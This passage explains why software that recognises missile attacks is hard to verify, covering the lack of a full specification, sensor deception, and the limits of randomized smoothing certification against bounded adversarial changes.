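To prove that the software recognises attacks correctly, engineers would need a specification that gives the right answer for every possible set of measurements. Nobody has one, and for some measurements no single answer is right. For example, early measurements like those of the Soviet training launch in 1980 could also come from the start of a war. Engineers can specify parts of the task, such as "report high confidence only if both a satellite and a radar have detected a launch". They might write a program that follows this rule without fault, but it would still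 report high confidence in a false attack if an adversary deceived both sensors.

Randomized smoothing requires a limit on what the adversary can change, but not a specification of the attack. It would certify that the classification stays the same if the adversary alters the measurements by less than some amount R. Someone would then have to show, from the physics of the sensor, that an adversary cannot alter them by R or more. That may be possible for weak interference with a signal. It is much harder when a government decides what kind of missile to build and how to fly it, because the resulting measurements can be far from any the developers have seen.
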